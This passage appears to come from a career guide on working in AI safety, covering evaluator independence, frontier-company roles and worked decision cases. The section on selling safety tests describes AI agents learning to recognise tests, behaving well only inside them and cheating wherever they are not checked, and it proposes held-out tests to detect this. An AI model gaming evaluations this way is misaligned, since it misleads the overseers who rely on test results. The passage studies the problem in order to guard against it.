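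| University | Mostly public models | High | Usually small, but everyone can use a published breakthrough | High, unless a company funds the work |
| Company that only applies AI | Models that any customer can buy | The company decides | Small, though it may pay frontier companies for their models | Has a stake in its own products, less in who builds AGI |

A few outsiders now have very good access to AI companies' internal systems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic has given six METR evaluators desks and company equipment. For its report on February and March 2026, METR also used the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Most people at nonprofits have nothing like this access, but they can still do useful work. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations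 of Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models that METR did without the developers' help.

Even a single evaluator's freedom to publish can vary a lot. METR's report on the four companies says that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from a few exceptions it points out. By contrast, Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from METR's November assessment. Evaluators also keep some information confidential themselves. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

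Government institutes also see some models early. In a survey, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with the American and British institutes, and that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model. These institutes can't pay as much as companies, and governments can change their priorities. In 2025 both governments removed "safety" from their institute's name.

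An evaluator's independence depends heavily on who pays it. METR is funded mainly by donations. It has taken no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier companies, though it accepts free use of the companies' models. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a very different arrangement, in which Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic says that pooled or government money would be better but isn't available yet. A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Accenture's business relationship with Anthropic could create a similar conflict of interest.

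The disadvantage of working at a university or small nonprofit varies by field. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a 2026 Cognitive Revolution interview with 80,000 Hours co-founder Ben Todd, host Nathan Labenz suggests that interpretability researchers can still discover plenty in openly available models, because people understand so little about any model. Labenz thinks alignment research is different, since new kinds of misbehaviour may appear first in the strongest models. Todd agrees that it depends on the project, and adds that frontier companies are well placed to put safety methods into practice, but that Redwood Research, which is outside those companies, helped pioneer work on controlling untrustworthy AI.

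A company that applies AI, for example in medicine, is a good place to learn engineering without working on frontier models. Expert 11 thinks even basic capabilities work at a small company is probably fine, as long as it doesn't advance the state of the art or help people get around the safeguards of larger developers.

### Which jobs at a frontier company?

In its review of frontier companies, last substantially revised in August 2024, 80,000 Hours recommends jobs aimed directly at preventing a catastrophe, such as alignment research and security, and mostly advises against others. It also recommends some governance research and advocacy, but more warily, because people in those jobs help a company shape the rules that it and its competitors will have to follow. A few jobs don't fit neatly into either group, such as an operations job that helps a safety team work with the rest of the company.

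The review's rule of thumb is to avoid work if one of its main effects is to speed up progress towards transformative AI. 80,000 Hours considers this reasonable until people know how to build such systems safely, but doesn't treat it as decisive in every case.

80,000 Hours' 2026 job board follows the same division. It lists 39 jobs at Anthropic and 28 each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and includes only safety, policy and security jobs at these companies. But its advice has become more urgent. In *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), the board's manager calls it "quite plausible" that transformative AI will arrive within five years. The board has stopped advertising mid-level and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. It still advertises junior jobs in these fields because they can teach skills that people may later use in AI work.

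In the same year, Todd still says the answer is complicated. Todd wants anyone who joins a frontier company to have a concrete strategy and to know why they can't carry it out elsewhere. People who conclude that the most useful job in the world is also famous and highly paid should question their motives, because that conclusion is very convenient for them.

### A student whose discovery speeds up training

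Suppose a doctoral student in interpretability works out why one part of a language model learns slowly and wants to publish the finding. Fixing the problem lets small models reach the same performance with 20% less computing power.

A method that cuts the compute needed for training by 20% is AGI-bottleneck work if it also helps large models. If the amount of training that companies can effectively do doubles every year, that saving equals about four months of progress. Most such improvements stop helping as models grow. If this one has a 5% chance of working at the frontier, the expected acceleration is about six days, or less if the companies would soon have found the improvement themselves.

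Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad acceleration is. Christiano guessed that speeding up capabilities by a day does ten times as much harm as speeding up safety research by a day does good. If so, the discovery has to advance the whole field of safety by about two months to break even, which few dissertations do. If the harm and the good are equal, six days are enough. Someone who thinks faster progress now does no net harm has no reason to hold back. The student's estimate of the odds matters just as much. If the chance of success at the frontier is 0.1% rather than 5%, the discovery needs to advance safety by only a little over a day, even with Christiano's figure.

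The remaining questions help the student decide what to publish. The explanation may help other researchers inspect models, while the faster training does little for alignment. The student could therefore publish the explanation without the training experiments, though a good engineer might guess the training improvement from it. Testing the improvement on much larger models would be riskier, because a convincing result would give companies a reason to invest in it. A student who isn't prepared to keep such a result private probably shouldn't run the test.

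Expert 5 would want the improvement kept secret whatever the odds. Expert 8 would worry much less, partly because some insights important to safety will probably come from work that now looks like capabilities research. Expert 6's approach falls between these and seems right here. The student should show the result to two or three people who understand large-scale training before deciding. If those people think the improvement is unlikely to work on large models, the student should publish the explanation.

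### An engineer who wants to learn at a frontier company

An engineer worried about AI has an offer to work on post-training at a frontier company. The engineer plans to learn how the best models work and then move to a safety organisation.

The engineer first needs to find out what the team does, since "post-training" covers many kinds of work. Teaching a model to admit uncertainty makes it more useful but probably doesn't bring AGI much closer, whereas teaching it to finish week-long programming projects may well be bottleneck work. Expert 6 advises against taking on bottleneck work just to learn.

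If the work isn't on a bottleneck, several of the other experts would support the plan. Expert 1, who generally favours such jobs for junior engineers, also suggests asking about the safety team, because people often wrongly assume they must choose between a pure capabilities job and no job. An engineer can sometimes shift towards safety projects after joining, which makes the experience more relevant.

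Timelines can change the answer. In the earlier example, three years of capabilities work did one unit of harm a year, and ten years of safety work followed. Suppose instead that work can make a difference for only the next five years, which leaves two for safety. If p is the chance that the engineer really changes jobs, the expected result is

2p − 2(1 − p) − 3 = 4p − 5.

That is negative even if the engineer is certain to leave. If one year in the job taught just as much, four years would remain for safety, and the result would be

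4p − 4(1 − p) − 1 = 8p − 5.

The plan would then do more good than harm if the chance of leaving were above 62.5%. So someone with short timelines should learn quickly or start in safety straight away, while someone who expects AGI in 20 years has time for a longer apprenticeship. 80,000 Hours similarly recommends weighing career stage against how urgent the risks are.

The engineer's trust in the company matters too. Todd doesn't entirely rule out joining a company to help it beat less safety-conscious rivals. To judge how safety-conscious a company is, Todd recommends looking at specific decisions, such as whether it kept a commitment when that was expensive, rather than at "good vibes". The 80,000 Hours review gives similar advice and warns that employees are a biased source, because companies tend to hire people who believe in what the company is doing.

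The engineer's next employer, such as a government or an independent evaluator, may also worry about loyalty to a former company, especially if the engineer still owns shares in that company. An engineer who hopes to become an evaluator should therefore be willing to sell them.

In most cases the engineer should ask for a safety job at the same company and compare the offer with jobs at nonprofits and companies that apply AI. The post-training job is reasonable if those alternatives don't work out, the work isn't on a bottleneck, and the engineer sets a date for leaving.

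### A nonprofit asked to sell its tests

A nonprofit has written 200 tests of whether AI agents behave safely, and a frontier company offers to buy them as training environments. There is plenty of money for this. Barber and Denain cite a 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year.

The effect on timelines depends on what the tests contain. If each one is a long, realistic programming task with a check for cheating at the end, the company is also buying programming practice for its agent, which could be bottleneck work. An agent learns fewer general skills from short tests of whether it asks permission before deleting files. A profitable sale may also encourage other safety groups to write whatever developers will pay for.

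The effect on misalignment is harder to predict. Training may make the model behave well everywhere, or teach it to recognise the tests and behave well only in them. Expert 8 warns that even a pure gain in safety can be dangerous if it hides evidence of a later problem or encourages a company to release a model it would otherwise have withheld. An agent that no longer cheats wherever researchers check could do both.

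The nonprofit can guard against this by reserving some tests. Suppose it sells 170 and reserves 30. After training, the model passes 95% of the tests it practised on but only 70% of the reserved ones, which suggests that it partly learned the tests. With 30 reserved tests, chance could move the 70% by about 16 percentage points either way, so the 25-point gap is probably real. With only ten, the margin would be about 28 points, and the gap could be due to chance. The reserved tests should also look different from the others, or the model may pass them by recognising the style.

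There are good reasons to sell safety products. *The case for AGI safety products* argues that much of today's safety work will carry over to more powerful systems if they develop from current ones, and that better evaluation tools would adapt especially easily. The income could pay for more research, and nonprofits need money to keep good people. Barnes says METR has to compete directly with frontier companies for staff.

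But a nonprofit that evaluates the same company should refuse its money. If the company supplied 40% of the nonprofit's budget, one harsh report could end that income, and readers would have reason to doubt a favourable one. The nonprofit could still offer the less sensitive tests free to every developer. That would protect its independence, but the tests could still improve capabilities. A group that does no evaluations could reasonably sell tests that teach little general skill, provided it can withhold enough of them and the company agrees to share its results on the tests it buys.

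The decision depends mainly on whether training on safety tests produces behaviour that lasts outside them. A researcher who thinks it does should want every company to have the tests, perhaps even if they make agents somewhat more capable. But if the researcher thinks such training mostly teaches models to pass the tests, they should use the tests only for measurement.

### Precautions for people who join

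80,000 Hours advises anyone who joins a frontier company to keep close friends outside it, so that not everyone they talk to depends on the company's success for their income. This is partly to protect against value drift. A researcher may also be able to spend some working time with an outside safety group. Expert 4 leans towards recommending a capabilities job for learning if the person keeps seeing people who worry about AI and reading their work, and against it otherwise. Expert 1 would be most excited by an alignment researcher who spends some time inside AI companies and some outside them.

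Most people prefer to keep a friendship pleasant, so Todd recommends finding a few friends who are willing to say when someone is going wrong. Todd also suggests giving them written commitments of the form "if this happens, I will do that", because standards tend to slip gradually. The engineer could write, "If I am still in post-training on 1 January 2028, or if my team starts work on making pretraining cheaper, I will look for another job." A friend can easily check that, whereas a promise to leave "if things get bad" is much easier to explain away.

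New employees should also watch how their job changes. A manager may move someone from monitoring agents to making them faster through a series of requests that are each reasonable. 80,000 Hours recommends that employees speak up about the most important problems, and act if the job no longer has the effect they took it to have.

A researcher also needs enough savings to leave a job. Someone who spends $8,000 a month and might need nine months to find another job should have at least $72,000 saved. Shares they would lose by leaving don't count, and shares they can't easily sell aren't much help. A bigger salary can make it harder to leave if it leads them to spend more. At $15,000 a month, they would need $135,000. Expert 10 advises people to keep asking whether they could still change jobs, and whether their recent decisions have made that harder.

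These precautions won't make a harmful job good, and personal fit matters too. 80,000 Hours thinks frontier companies better suit people who understand the risks very well, think for themselves, and are less sensitive than average to incentives and social pressure. Todd doubts that most people can work for long at a company whose mission they reject, and says they tend to quit within a couple of years.

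For people already working at AI companies, the more urgent question may be how to use their position. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* says their influence may disappear soon and gives examples of people who have used theirs. OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and got some clarifications and commitments. Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance team, became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute.
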